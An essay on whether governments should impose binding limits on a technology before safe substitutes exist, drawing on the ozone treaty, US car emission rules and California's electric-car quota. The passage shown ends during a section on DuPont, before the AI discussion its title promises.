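# Binding limits on a technology before safe substitutes exist: ozone, precaution, technology assessment and AI

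## Binding limits, substitutes and the ozone treaty in outline

Governments usually restrict a dangerous technology once something safer can replace it. Occasionally they act earlier, while the replacement is still untested, too expensive or nonexistent. The most frequently cited example is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting the chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that shields life from the sun's ultraviolet light. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit the treaty with halting 99 per cent of world production of those chemicals. They helped to run its institutions, so they are hardly neutral, but few people dispute that it worked. People disagree about what made it possible, and the answer bears on whether a safe replacement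 must exist before the law limits other dangerous technologies, including powerful AI.

A binding limit is a legal duty to cut, cap or stop an activity, with consequences for breaking it. Much of what people did about ozone falls outside that definition. Shoppers boycotted spray cans, companies pledged to give up solvents, and governments promised one another to cooperate on research. All of this helped, but a company can drop a pledge once it becomes expensive. A substitute is anything that meets the same need as the restricted technology, not only a rival product. People use refrigerants to keep food cold, for example, and there may be several ways to do that.

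### What CFCs did, and why they were hard to replace

The treaty's main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), molecules made only of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers working for General Motors and its refrigerator division, Frigidaire, identified them as refrigerants in 1928. Unlike the refrigerants then in use, CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable. They also did not corrode the pipes and cost little to make, so DuPont and its competitors spent the next four decades finding other uses for them. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), prepared for the treaty's members, attributes 25 per cent of world consumption at the end of the 1980s to refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps, and another 25 per cent to foam-making. About 16 per cent was CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, metal parts and clothes. Aerosol cans accounted for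 much of the remainder. The treaty also covered halons, related gases containing bromine, which put out fires without soaking the equipment.

A CFC's useful properties follow from its structure, as Dugoua (2021) explains in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, so a chemical that behaves like a CFC more or less has to resemble one, but with less chlorine. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Such molecules break down sooner in the atmosphere and do far less harm to ozone. But each is a slightly different fluid, so chemists had to learn how toxic it was, how it behaved under pressure and how to make it in bulk, while engineers adapted equipment built for a different fluid. Much of that equipment lasts a long time, and UNEP expected full substitution in existing cooling systems to take up to 15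 or 20 years. For solvents, by contrast, there were dozens of partial substitutes for CFC-113, but no single one suited every user.

### Four kinds of substitute

A drop-in product replaces the old one with little other change. When the American company SC Johnson switched its sprays to hydrocarbon propellants, customers used the cans as before. Makers of foam food packaging got permission to use HCFC-22 in place of CFC-12. Whether a product counts as drop-in is a matter of degree. Carmakers chose the refrigerant HFC-134a to replace CFC-12 in air conditioners, but they first had to check that it would not damage the system's materials or spoil its lubricants. Engineers began to describe such cases as "near drop-in".

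A not-in-kind substitute does the same job in a different way. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean electronics with a water-based process as effectively as with CFC-113. Pump sprays, roll-ons and deodorant sticks are also not-in-kind substitutes.

Containment and recycling let people keep using a dangerous substance while preventing its escape. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), carmakers and repair shops developed machines to recover the refrigerant from car air conditioners during servicing, and within a year suppliers had sold more than $2 billion worth of them, according to Andersen and colleagues. They also report that testing and training accounted for 90 per cent of halon emissions. Fire crews could therefore prevent most of the damage by no longer using halon in tests and training, while leaving their halon systems in place.

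Doing without means giving up the product or a step in making it. Some electronics firms adopted a soldering method that left boards clean enough to skip washing, which was partly a new method and partly doing without. Halons were harder to do without. In 1989 no other chemical matched them, and UNEP warned that phasing them out completely without new substitutes would mean accepting a greater risk of fire.

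If this last kind counts as a substitute, then strictly speaking every technology has one, because people can always do without it if they accept some loss. The argument then becomes how much they would lose, which is probably the better argument to have. Anyone who claims "there is no substitute" therefore also needs to state what the loss would be.

The mix of replacements differed from what experts had expected. UNEP estimated in 1989 that HCFCs and HFCs together might capture up to 40 per cent of the CFC market by 2000. In 2017, Andersen and colleagues found that only about 15 per cent of the applications that had used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to fluorinated ones. The other 85 per cent or so had switched to not-in-kind methods, containment or doing without. The two figures measure different things, and a count of applications weights a hairspray and a hospital's cooling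 plant equally. Dugoua points out that the most critical uses, such as air conditioning, did need a chemical replacement. Still, someone who considered only substitute chemicals in 1987 would have missed most of the eventual solutions.

### Known, proven and cheap

The word "available" is also ambiguous. An available substitute may be known on paper, meaning that someone has described it and perhaps made it in a laboratory. It may be proven in use, so that buyers can rely on it at full scale and regulators have the safety results they need. Or it may be cheap enough that people would choose it without being told to.

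Dugoua traces the earliest patents on HCFCs and HFCs to the 1930s, half a century before the treaty, but few of the candidates were proven by the time of the treaty. In mid-1989, several chemical companies had begun building plants for them on the basis of early toxicology results, but the final results were still at least two years away. Producers had dropped their research programmes around 1981, when they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated three to five times, or roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram, given CFC prices of $1.30 to $1.75 at the time. UNEP's 1989 estimate was again two to five times, so the expected cost had hardly changed in eight years, even though companies were by then building plants.

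Hydrocarbon propellants for sprays had passed all three tests by the late 1970s. They were so much cheaper than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch to them, with the government's support.

A substitute's price per kilogram is also a poor guide to what users pay. UNEP noted that cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of most finished products, dry cleaning aside, so a substitute solvent that cost several times as much as the old one might barely change the price of a computer.

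A good deal of the quarrel over whether substitutes existed in 1987 comes from people using one of these meanings against another.

### From a warning to a phase-out, 1974 to 1992

CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they were so stable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability also meant nothing in the lower atmosphere would remove them. The molecules would drift upward for decades until they reached the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys ozone in a cycle that sets the atom free again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and convenience sprays, which then produced about half of the world's ozone-depleting emissions.

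The United States banned most of those sprays in 1978. Three federal agencies issued the order in March. It prohibited bulk CFCs for most aerosols from 15 October, the filling of cans from 15 December, and the shipment of old stock between states from 15 April 1979, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Some inhalers, aircraft maintenance sprays and other essential products stayed legal. The EPA (1993) later estimated that the ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95 per cent and removed nearly half of total US CFC consumption.

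It is less clear how much of that the law caused. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the ban. That looks too strong, because the EPA announcement put releases from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and still about 300 million in 1977, a fall of roughly two-fifths. Either way, substitutes for this use were already available when the ban arrived. Nothing comparable happened for the uses that were harder to replace. The EPA proposed a freeze on them in 1980, but American industry blocked it.

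The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was the first global agreement on protecting the ozone layer, but it was not a binding limit in the sense used here. The text, reprinted in UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), obliges members to take "appropriate measures", share research and cooperate on later rules, but it contains no numerical limits. Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported severe thinning of the ozone over Antarctica every spring, known as the "ozone hole".

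Some two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze each member's CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then required cuts of 20 and 50 per cent, with similar rules for production (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Developing countries that used little could delay compliance for ten years. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Dugoua credits these trade measures, and the threat of wider ones, with making the agreement economically binding. The treaty left members to decide at their first meeting how to deal with those that broke the limits.

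Under a clause that deserves more attention, members could call off the 50 per cent cut by a two-thirds vote, provided that the countries in favour accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. They were to consider expert assessments when deciding. Without that majority the cut went ahead, so those with doubts about substitutes had to persuade enough other members to stop it.

The treaty was signed in 1987, before there was strong evidence that CFCs and halons had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. UNEP described its basis as a theoretical prediction that ozone loss would follow if these chemicals kept accumulating. The finding that the agreed cuts were far too small also came after the signing. Even if every country complied, the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the following century. Expert panels on technology, forerunners of the Technology and Economic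 Assessment Panel (TEAP) that advises the treaty's members, reported in the same year that industry could cut its use of the controlled CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. Members tightened the limits in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The table gives the main steps for industrial countries, measured against 1986 levels.

| Agreement | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No limit | No limit |
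| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989; 20% cut from July 1993; 50% cut from July 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995; 85% cut from 1997; zero from 2000 | 50% cut from 1995; zero from 2000, except essential uses |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994; zero from 1996, except essential uses | Zero from 1994, except essential uses |

In five years, then, the duty on CFCs went from halving them by 1998 to ending nearly all production and consumption by 1996.

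### Three readings of the record

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators at Montreal, argued that binding limits create substitutes, because the treaty pushed industry in directions it had thought impossible two years earlier. Others hold that limits work only when substitutes are already in sight. Dugoua cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who held that the agreement largely suited American manufacturers that had already begun to move to safer alternatives. A third view is that a limit can be right even if no substitute arrives, when waiting for certainty risks catastrophic or irreversible harm. This view draws on the precautionary principle, which *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) identifies in the treaty.

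## The view that binding limits bring substitutes into being

Benedick's argument starts with a company deciding whether to replace CFCs. In 1987 experts expected the substitutes to cost several times as much. A foam-maker that switched alone would have paid several dollars more per kilogram than its competitors, and its customers would not have noticed any difference in the foam. Chemical companies could also work out that a plant making substitutes would have almost no customers as long as CFCs stayed legal and cheap. The producers that dropped their research around 1981 did so as the threat of further American regulation was fading.

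A binding limit restricts the supply of CFCs, which makes them more expensive and narrows the price gap with substitutes. Producers also know when their customers will need something else, so they can work out when to start toxicity tests or order equipment. Benedick emphasized this certainty most. And because competitors face the same limit, a foam-maker can raise its prices to cover the substitute without losing business to someone who still uses CFCs. Dugoua found that patenting on CFC substitutes rose after the treaty, as this account would predict.

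Once some users have switched cheaply, political support for further cuts grows. Governments learn that these cuts will cost less than industry had told them, and companies that have invested in the substitute start to want the old product off the market. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, made this feedback central to *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He argued that the modest cuts agreed in 1987 led engineers in the affected industries to look for substitutes, that the treaty's expert panels collected what the engineers found, and that governments then accepted limits they would have refused earlier. On this account, it matters less that halving CFC use was far too little to protect the ozone layer, because the first limit only had to be strict enough to start the search.

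Stephen Andersen, an EPA official who helped run those panels, pays more attention to the companies that bought CFCs. A buyer whose supply is shrinking does not mind whether the substitute is another chemical or a different process. AT&T, a CFC customer, came up with a water-based cleaning process that CFC producers had little reason to look for, since it would have ended their sales of solvent.

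Charles Sabel and David Victor add an argument about learning in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). According to a summary by the International Science Council (2022), a federation of scientific bodies, negotiators began with only a "thin" consensus about the danger and wrote provisions without much detail. Chemical companies and local regulators had to find the solutions themselves, in the places where people would use them, while regular monitoring helped members learn which experiments had worked. A member that missed its target could expect help before punishment. Benedick credits the limit itself with most of the effect, whereas Sabel and Victor's argument implies that a limit without a way to compare results might leave many firms failing separately.

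The two conflict somewhat, because a deadline is a weaker threat when everyone knows it may change. The conflict was mild under the Montreal Protocol because nearly all the revisions made the limits stricter.

### Making a deadline believable

All of this depends on companies believing that the limit will take effect on the set date. If they expect the government to give way at the last minute, they will do better to spend their money on lobbying than on developing substitutes. Under a treaty, they can also avoid the limit by moving production to a country that has not joined.

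The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions closed most of that route. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, along with products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also agreed to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards. A country outside the treaty could still make as many CFCs as it liked, but it lost potential customers every time another country joined. The International Science Council credits the restrictions with bringing in more members and preventing free riding, in which a country enjoys the protection that others pay for.

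A threat was not enough for poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage and where many people were about to buy a first refrigerator. China and India stayed out in 1987. At the London meeting in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of switching. If a factory converts its refrigerator line, for example, the fund pays for the conversion and the owner pays for the rest of the factory. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2010 all 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs and halons, according to the International Science Council. The fund probably also helped the makers of substitutes by giving them customers in countries that would otherwise have kept buying CFCs.

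The ozone treaty is still an awkward test of this view, because some of the substitutes had at least been identified when governments signed. In 1970, by contrast, the US Congress set limits on car exhaust that no car on the road could meet.

### Congress picks a date

Carmakers eventually complied with the law by using the catalytic converter, which was already familiar. In the converter, exhaust gas flows over a metal such as platinum, on whose surface unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Carmakers' own researchers called it the most promising approach in 1957, but the companies did not pursue it.

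Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US transport department, describes what first moved carmakers to act. A California law of 1963 required exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical devices existed at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not install any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalysts from companies outside the car industry. By August the carmakers said they could meet the requirement for the 1966 models with engine adjustments of their own. This rule did depend on a substitute already existing, and it worked because companies other than the regulated ones could supply one.

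Federal efforts were slower. The health secretary told Congress in 1967 that the technology had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Leventhal (1973) quoted this testimony in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the main court ruling on the later law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

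The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 cars to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for 1976 cars. President Nixon's administration had proposed a 1980 deadline. Daniels, Follett and Davis's *The Making of the Clean Air Act* traces the earlier date to Senator Thomas Eagleton, who did not claim to know whether industry could meet it. Eagleton thought that without a date nothing would happen until the 1990s or later, and told colleagues that Congress might well amend the law within a few years. Senator Howard Baker wanted the date in the statute so that companies could not lobby an official to move it. But their committee worried that too early a date would discredit the law.

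The senators had some private encouragement. During a tense meeting, a General Motors engineer followed a committee lawyer to the men's room and told him, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." Others anonymously sent the committee internal company documents that undercut the industry's public position. This does not prove that the 1975 deadline was feasible, and Russell Train, who later had to enforce it as head of the EPA, called the date arbitrary.

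Lawyers and economists call such a law a technology-forcing rule, one that requires a result existing technology cannot yet deliver at acceptable cost. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, emphasises that Congress specified the result and let the companies choose the device. The EPA converted the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

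Congress also let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith to meet them and shown that effective technology was not available, if a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate otherwise, and if the delay was essential to the public interest.

### The hearings

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors all applied for the extra year in the spring of 1972. The carmakers testified that nobody could mass-produce the necessary technology in time. Engelhard, a precious-metals company developing a converter with Ford, disagreed. It had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the limits and saw no reason it should not last 50,000. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy. Later that year Engelhard announced a full 50,000-mile run, and Ford complained that the driving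 pattern was wrong. By then Ford had contracted to buy up to 60 per cent of its converters from Engelhard. Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier, which Engelhard's officials described as punishment. Chrysler said it did so to save money.

Neither an EPA official listening to this nor the companies themselves had an easy way of knowing who was right. A legal settlement had barred carmakers since 1969 from sharing research on emissions, and Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, argues that the EPA's hearings and assessments established how far the technology had come. Lee (2013), in *Engineering the Environment*, describes how engineers at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor compared the manufacturers' failures and, when one company had solved a problem, told the others. In some of Ford's test cars the catalyst's core had slipped out of its metal can, so the EPA recommended the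 clamshell mounting that Chrysler was using. This is close to what Sabel and Victor have in mind, although here the government had caused part of the ignorance itself, through the settlement.

William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, refused the extra year in May 1972. The evidence was thin. Companies had submitted data on about 500 test cars, of which one met the limits, and no car had run the full 50,000 miles. The EPA therefore relied on a forecast:

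emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The results depended almost entirely on the last number, the factor for how emissions change as a car ages. For Ford's cars the EPA used an average of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.30 grams per mile at the start would finish at 0.24 and pass with the EPA's factor, but would finish at 0.75 and fail badly with the Academy's. General Motors had not tested its cars with the preferred converter, so the EPA took results from cars with no converter and estimated how much an Engelhard model would have reduced their emissions.

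### Which mistake is worse?

The companies sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal accepted that regulation could force companies to develop new technology. He held that "available" technology did not have to be finished on the day a company applied. The EPA could rely on predictions of progress if it showed that its method was reliable, but it had not shown this.

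The ruling also considered the consequences of a wrong decision. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearings that the agency should keep the 1975 deadline because wrongly keeping it would be easier to correct than wrongly delaying it. If nobody could comply in 1975, the EPA could relax the limit. If it granted an unnecessary delay, companies would already have relied on it. People who favour early limits are likely to find this argument attractive.

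Leventhal thought the incentives were backwards, because the company that took the deadline most seriously would suffer most if it was withdrawn. The EPA could in theory halt car production, but one American job in seven depended on the industry, and everyone knew that the government would not use that power. If General Motors failed to comply, the government would relax the limit for all companies, including Ford, which seemed to be ahead. Ford would by then have tooled up to build cars that cost more and drove worse than they needed to under the relaxed limit.

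A year's delay would do only modest damage, because 1974 cars already emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbon and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If the 1975 models drove badly enough, people might keep their old cars, and total pollution could even rise. The court therefore concluded that wrongly refusing the delay was riskier than wrongly granting it. It also held that a limited "safety valve" makes a strict rule easier to defend, and treated the 1976 date as absolute.

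This is a serious problem for the forcing view. A threat to close an entire industry is hard to believe, and if companies expect the government to back down late, each has a reason not to comply first. A threat to close a single site is more believable. Johnson recounts that in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a provision of the same act under which a state could shut down a power station or factory that missed a limit, even if no feasible technology existed to meet it. Commercial scrubbers that removed about 90 per cent of the sulphur from flue gas followed around 1980.

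For cars, Ruckelshaus found a way to give the companies the extra year they wanted without abandoning the leaders. His second decision, dated 11 April 1973 and printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), drew on better test results than the first. Six General Motors cars had now finished 50,000 miles; three met the limits and two almost did. Models accounting for 66 per cent of sales seemed almost certain to pass.

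By then Ruckelshaus was worried about mass production. The industry would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year and had never mass-produced any. He might have discounted the carmakers' warning about this if Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace had not given it too. Both companies made catalysts or their components, so the warning went against their own financial interest.

The EPA started with California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. It set interim limits there that were strict enough to require a catalyst on every 1975 passenger car, while most models sold elsewhere could comply without one. Each manufacturer would therefore have to learn to build cars with catalysts. Ford and General Motors had themselves proposed introducing catalysts in California first, and the decision made this binding. The EPA expected the complete emission system to cost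 about $160 more per car than the 1973 version, including $57 for the catalyst.

### What came on time and what came late

Carmakers introduced catalysts on schedule and fitted them to far more cars than the interim rules required. According to Dexter, General Motors put them on all its 1975 models, Chrysler on 75 per cent, Ford on 70 per cent and American Motors on a third.

General Motors had commercial reasons to favor converters. Earlier controls had worked by detuning the engine, which wasted fuel. A converter cleaned the exhaust afterwards, so engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. The company had also spent perhaps $215 million on the technology. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress in 1973 to freeze the limits at the 1974 level, General Motors testified that converters were ready and that the fuel savings would cover their $150 price. A few months earlier, it had warned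 the EPA about production breakdowns. Parson's political step, in which companies that have invested in the substitute begin to defend the limit, happened here within a year.

Congress postponed the limits after the oil embargo of 1973. Train postponed them again in March 1975, because EPA health researchers had found that converters emitted sulphuric acid and feared that it would harm people's lungs. The danger never materialised, and Lee reports that the agency's own car specialists had doubted it from the start. Congress revised the schedule again in 1977.

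| Pollutant | Limit and date under the 1970 act (grams per mile) | Actual limit for 1975 cars | When the original limit took effect nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 (California 0.9) | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 (California 9.0) | Early 1980s |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 (California 2.0) | Mid-1990s, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, the year Nixon's administration had originally proposed. A critic can say that the earlier deadline achieved only litigation. Eagleton would presumably reply that a 1980 deadline would have slipped too, which is easy to believe given the industry's history before 1970, though nobody can test it. The 1975 deadline did at least put catalysts on most new American cars five years before the limit took effect.

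Nitrogen oxides were a harder chemical problem. They form when fuel burns hot, so some of the changes that reduced hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide increased nitrogen oxides. A catalyst also has to add oxygen to the first two pollutants but remove it from nitrogen oxides. One catalyst can treat all three only if the engine takes in very close to 14.5 parts of air for each part of fuel. Slightly more air leaves nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and slightly less leaves hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. In July 1973 the EPA postponed the nitrogen oxide limit with hardly any argument, because carmakers, the Academy and the agency all agreed there had been little progress.

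The solution was the three-way catalyst, so called because it treats all three pollutants. A small computer adjusts the fuel mixture using readings from an oxygen sensor in the exhaust. A General Motors vice-president called the system "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976 California announced its results for a Volvo with the system. The car emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, within every limit Congress set in 1970, and it used less fuel than the ordinary Volvo. The car went on sale in California as a 1977 model, one year after the original deadline. Larger engines took longer, and General Motors planned to fit the system to all its cars from 1981.

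The Volvo results came out while Congress was considering whether to postpone the nitrogen oxide limit until 1985 or drop it. Dexter thinks federal limits would have been much weaker without the Volvo results.

### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the same state adopted a more ambitious rule. Its pollution regulator, the California Air Resources Board, required that zero-emission vehicles make up 2 per cent of the cars the seven largest carmakers offered for sale there in 1998, rising to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. General Motors had shown an electric prototype that January, which made the idea seem more realistic. In practice the rule meant battery cars, because no other type of car close to production ran without exhaust.

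The carmakers said the batteries were not good enough. In late 1995 a panel of battery experts appointed by the board agreed that advanced batteries would not be available in commercial quantities until about 2000 at the earliest. In March 1996 the board withdrew the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and accepted the companies' promise to put a few thousand demonstration cars on the road. It kept the 10 per cent quota for 2003, but later let companies meet most of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors, which had gone furthest, began leasing its EV1 in December 1996, nine months after the board withdrew the earlier quotas. The company had itself lobbied against the quota, but its position was much like the one Leventhal had feared for Ford.

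### Why one worked better than the other

Both rules required something that the industry could not yet sell, and in both cases the basic idea was old. Electric cars had been on the road at the start of the twentieth century, and companies had sold catalysts for mining machinery before anyone put them on cars. So knowing the basic idea cannot be enough for a limit to produce a substitute. The converter mostly needed work on durability and manufacturing, and test results were improving from one hearing to the next. The battery needed to store much more energy for its weight and price, and setting a deadline could not show engineers how to achieve that.

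Electric cars also required more of buyers than catalytic converters did. A carmaker could add a converter to a car that people already wanted, and the driver hardly noticed. If the catalyst failed, the car ran as before. The owner of a 1998 electric car would have had to accept a short range and long charging times. The board could require companies to offer such cars but could not make anyone buy them.

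Firms outside the car industry may have mattered most. Dexter points out that catalyst-makers had no other automotive products to endanger and a very large market to gain, so they could contradict the carmakers in public. They gave regulators a second expert opinion on the chemistry, and when some of them agreed with the carmakers about production risks, Ruckelshaus had good reason to listen. Bosch supplied the oxygen sensor and fuel injection for the three-way system, and Engelhard supplied the catalyst. Volvo and Saab wanted a technical advantage to sell because rising Swedish wages and a rising krona were making their cars expensive in America. Honda had already met the original 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no catalyst, which was possible because the law did not specify the device. California in the 1990s had outside suppliers too, but the battery-makers had no comparable technology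 to show.

The converter also depended on a different industry. Lead in petrol disables the catalyst by coating it, and carmakers had no control over what filling stations sold, so the EPA had to require suitable unleaded petrol by July 1974. If it had regulated only the cars, the carmakers would probably have been right that the technology would fail in ordinary use.

A short deadline has a drawback even when it succeeds, because it favours whatever companies can add to the existing product. Many experts in the early 1970s believed that the piston engine had to be replaced, and Congress had hoped that the law would push companies towards new kinds of engine. With five years to comply and billions of dollars invested in the piston engine, the companies concentrated on cleaning its exhaust. Johnson describes how the emission system's sensors and microprocessors led to computer control of the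 whole engine during the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody involved had anticipated, but it was still a piston engine. When electric cars began to sell in large numbers, they ran on lithium-ion batteries, which had first reached the market in consumer electronics.

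## The view that limits work only when substitutes are in sight, tested on the ozone record

California's quota did not produce a usable battery, and the catalytic converter was already an old idea when Congress set its deadline. A sceptic can take both cases to show that a law only speeds up a substitute that is nearly ready. Several scholars read the ozone treaty similarly. They argue that governments agreed to limit CFCs because giving them up had begun to look cheap, at least to the countries and companies that mattered most, and that Benedick reverses cause and effect.

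### Why treaties tend to ask for little

The most general version of this view comes from economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which asks what countries will agree to when nobody can force them to join a treaty or stay in it.

Suppose ten countries share an atmosphere, each can cut its emissions by one unit, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. A country acting alone will cut only if doing so costs it less than 1. But each cut is worth 10 to the ten countries together, so they would all be better off if everyone cut, as long as each cut costs less than 10.

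A treaty often closes only part of this gap. Suppose cutting a unit costs a country 2.5. If all ten countries cut, each gains 10, or 7.5 after the cost. A country that drops out still gains 9 from the others' cuts and pays nothing. The other nine can threaten to stop cutting if anyone leaves, but each would then lose the 6.5 it was still getting. They would be tempted to keep cutting, and a country thinking of leaving knows this. The threat becomes believable only once the treaty has shrunk to three members. If one of those three left, the other two would each be paying 2.5 to receive 2, so they would stop cutting.

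Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives the general rule. A country that cuts receives dz − c, where z is the number of countries cutting, d is what each cut is worth to it and c is the cost of its own cut. A country that does not cut receives bz, and in the simplest case b equals d. A stable treaty then has the smallest whole number of members greater than c/d. With d set at 1, the ten countries do as follows:

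| Cost of a unit | Who cuts | Total net gain | Total net gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All ten, with or without a treaty | 95 | 95 |
| 2.5 | Three members | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | Six members | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | Ten members | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries take part only at the two ends of the table. At a cost of 0.5, they don't need a treaty. At 9.5, they all join because if one left, the cuts would no longer be worthwhile for the rest, but each gains almost nothing. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries each pay 149 to receive 150. At 2.5, where a treaty could do the most good, seven of the ten stay out.

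Barrett considers protecting the ozone layer relatively cheap. For industrial countries, the benefit of banning the chemicals so far exceeded the cost that each would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. The harder tasks for the treaty were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Substitutes matter here because they lower the cost of cutting. If a new refrigerant lowers the cost of a cut from 2.5 to 0.5, countries that were refusing to cut will start doing so voluntarily, and they may well sign a treaty promising it. Anyone looking back would see a treaty followed by deep cuts and credit the treaty, even though the refrigerant caused most of them. This is a strong argument because it explains why successful treaties and cheap substitutes tend to occur together, without supposing that anyone lied or hid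 anything. But it treats countries as identical and costs as fixed, and the second assumption matters a great deal.

### What the United States and its chemical companies stood to gain

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, applies similar reasoning to the United States. He argues that the ozone negotiations were never a prisoner's dilemma for the country, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each does better by holding back. In 1987 the EPA and the president's Council of Economic Advisers both concluded that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The council found that preventing these deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's estimate. Cutting CFCs would therefore have been worth the cost to the United States even if it had acted alone.

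Its earlier behaviour fits this account. In 1983 the American government began to press for a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. It had already banned them at home, so other countries would have borne nearly all the cost. Britain, which earned a lot from exporting CFCs, led the opposition.

But a country that would gain from acting alone may still not act, and before the treaty the United States had restricted only sprays. In 1987 officials were still arguing over whether to accept more than a freeze. In Benedick's account, which Dugoua summarises, President Reagan unexpectedly overruled his administration, and Britain's presidency of the European Community ended in time for Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the Community's negotiators. If either of these things had not happened, the talks might have failed even with substitutes at the same stage of development.

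Sunstein's second argument is that American industry began to change its position in 1986 apparently because it had made progress on safe substitutes, and probably expected to outsell foreign competitors. The ban on sprays had also given American producers a reason to look for new products and left them with less to lose. European governments suspected that the Americans had already developed the substitutes in secret.

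In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010), the sociologist Brian Gareau calls the treaty the "best-case scenario" for the largest producers. A big company could absorb the cost of developing a new chemical more easily than a small one, and could patent the result. Gareau reports that the new chemicals earned up to ten times what CFCs had, and that the owners of the three smallest American producers had sold those businesses by 1989. The treaty's members took much longer to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide whose makers had no comparable prospect of profiting from a replacement.

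Gareau accepts that the substitutes were not ready in 1987. His version is therefore harder to refute than Sunstein's, because a large company would have had reason to support the treaty if it merely expected to develop substitutes before its competitors. The weakness is that he infers much of the motive from how that competition turned out.

In *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*, the science policy scholar Pielke (2012) argues that innovation came before the ozone treaty. In the usual account, scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty, and companies then invented the substitutes. Pielke argues that the historical record offers little support for any link in this sequence. He concludes that climate policy should start by making clean technology available, and he doubts that negotiated targets are the way to do that.

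For support he quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called this a chicken-and-egg problem. She wrote that there could be no substitutes without regulation, but that many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes. The first half is Benedick's view. A promise of substitutes is also much less than an invention, so it matters what the companies actually had in 1987.

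### DuPont and the experts in 1987

DuPont made about half the CFCs sold in the United States. In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland's paper, it invited other manufacturers to discuss what became of the roughly one billion pounds of fluorocarbons that escaped every year. Andersen and colleagues report that 19 companies then set up a research panel, which eventually spent at least $20 million.

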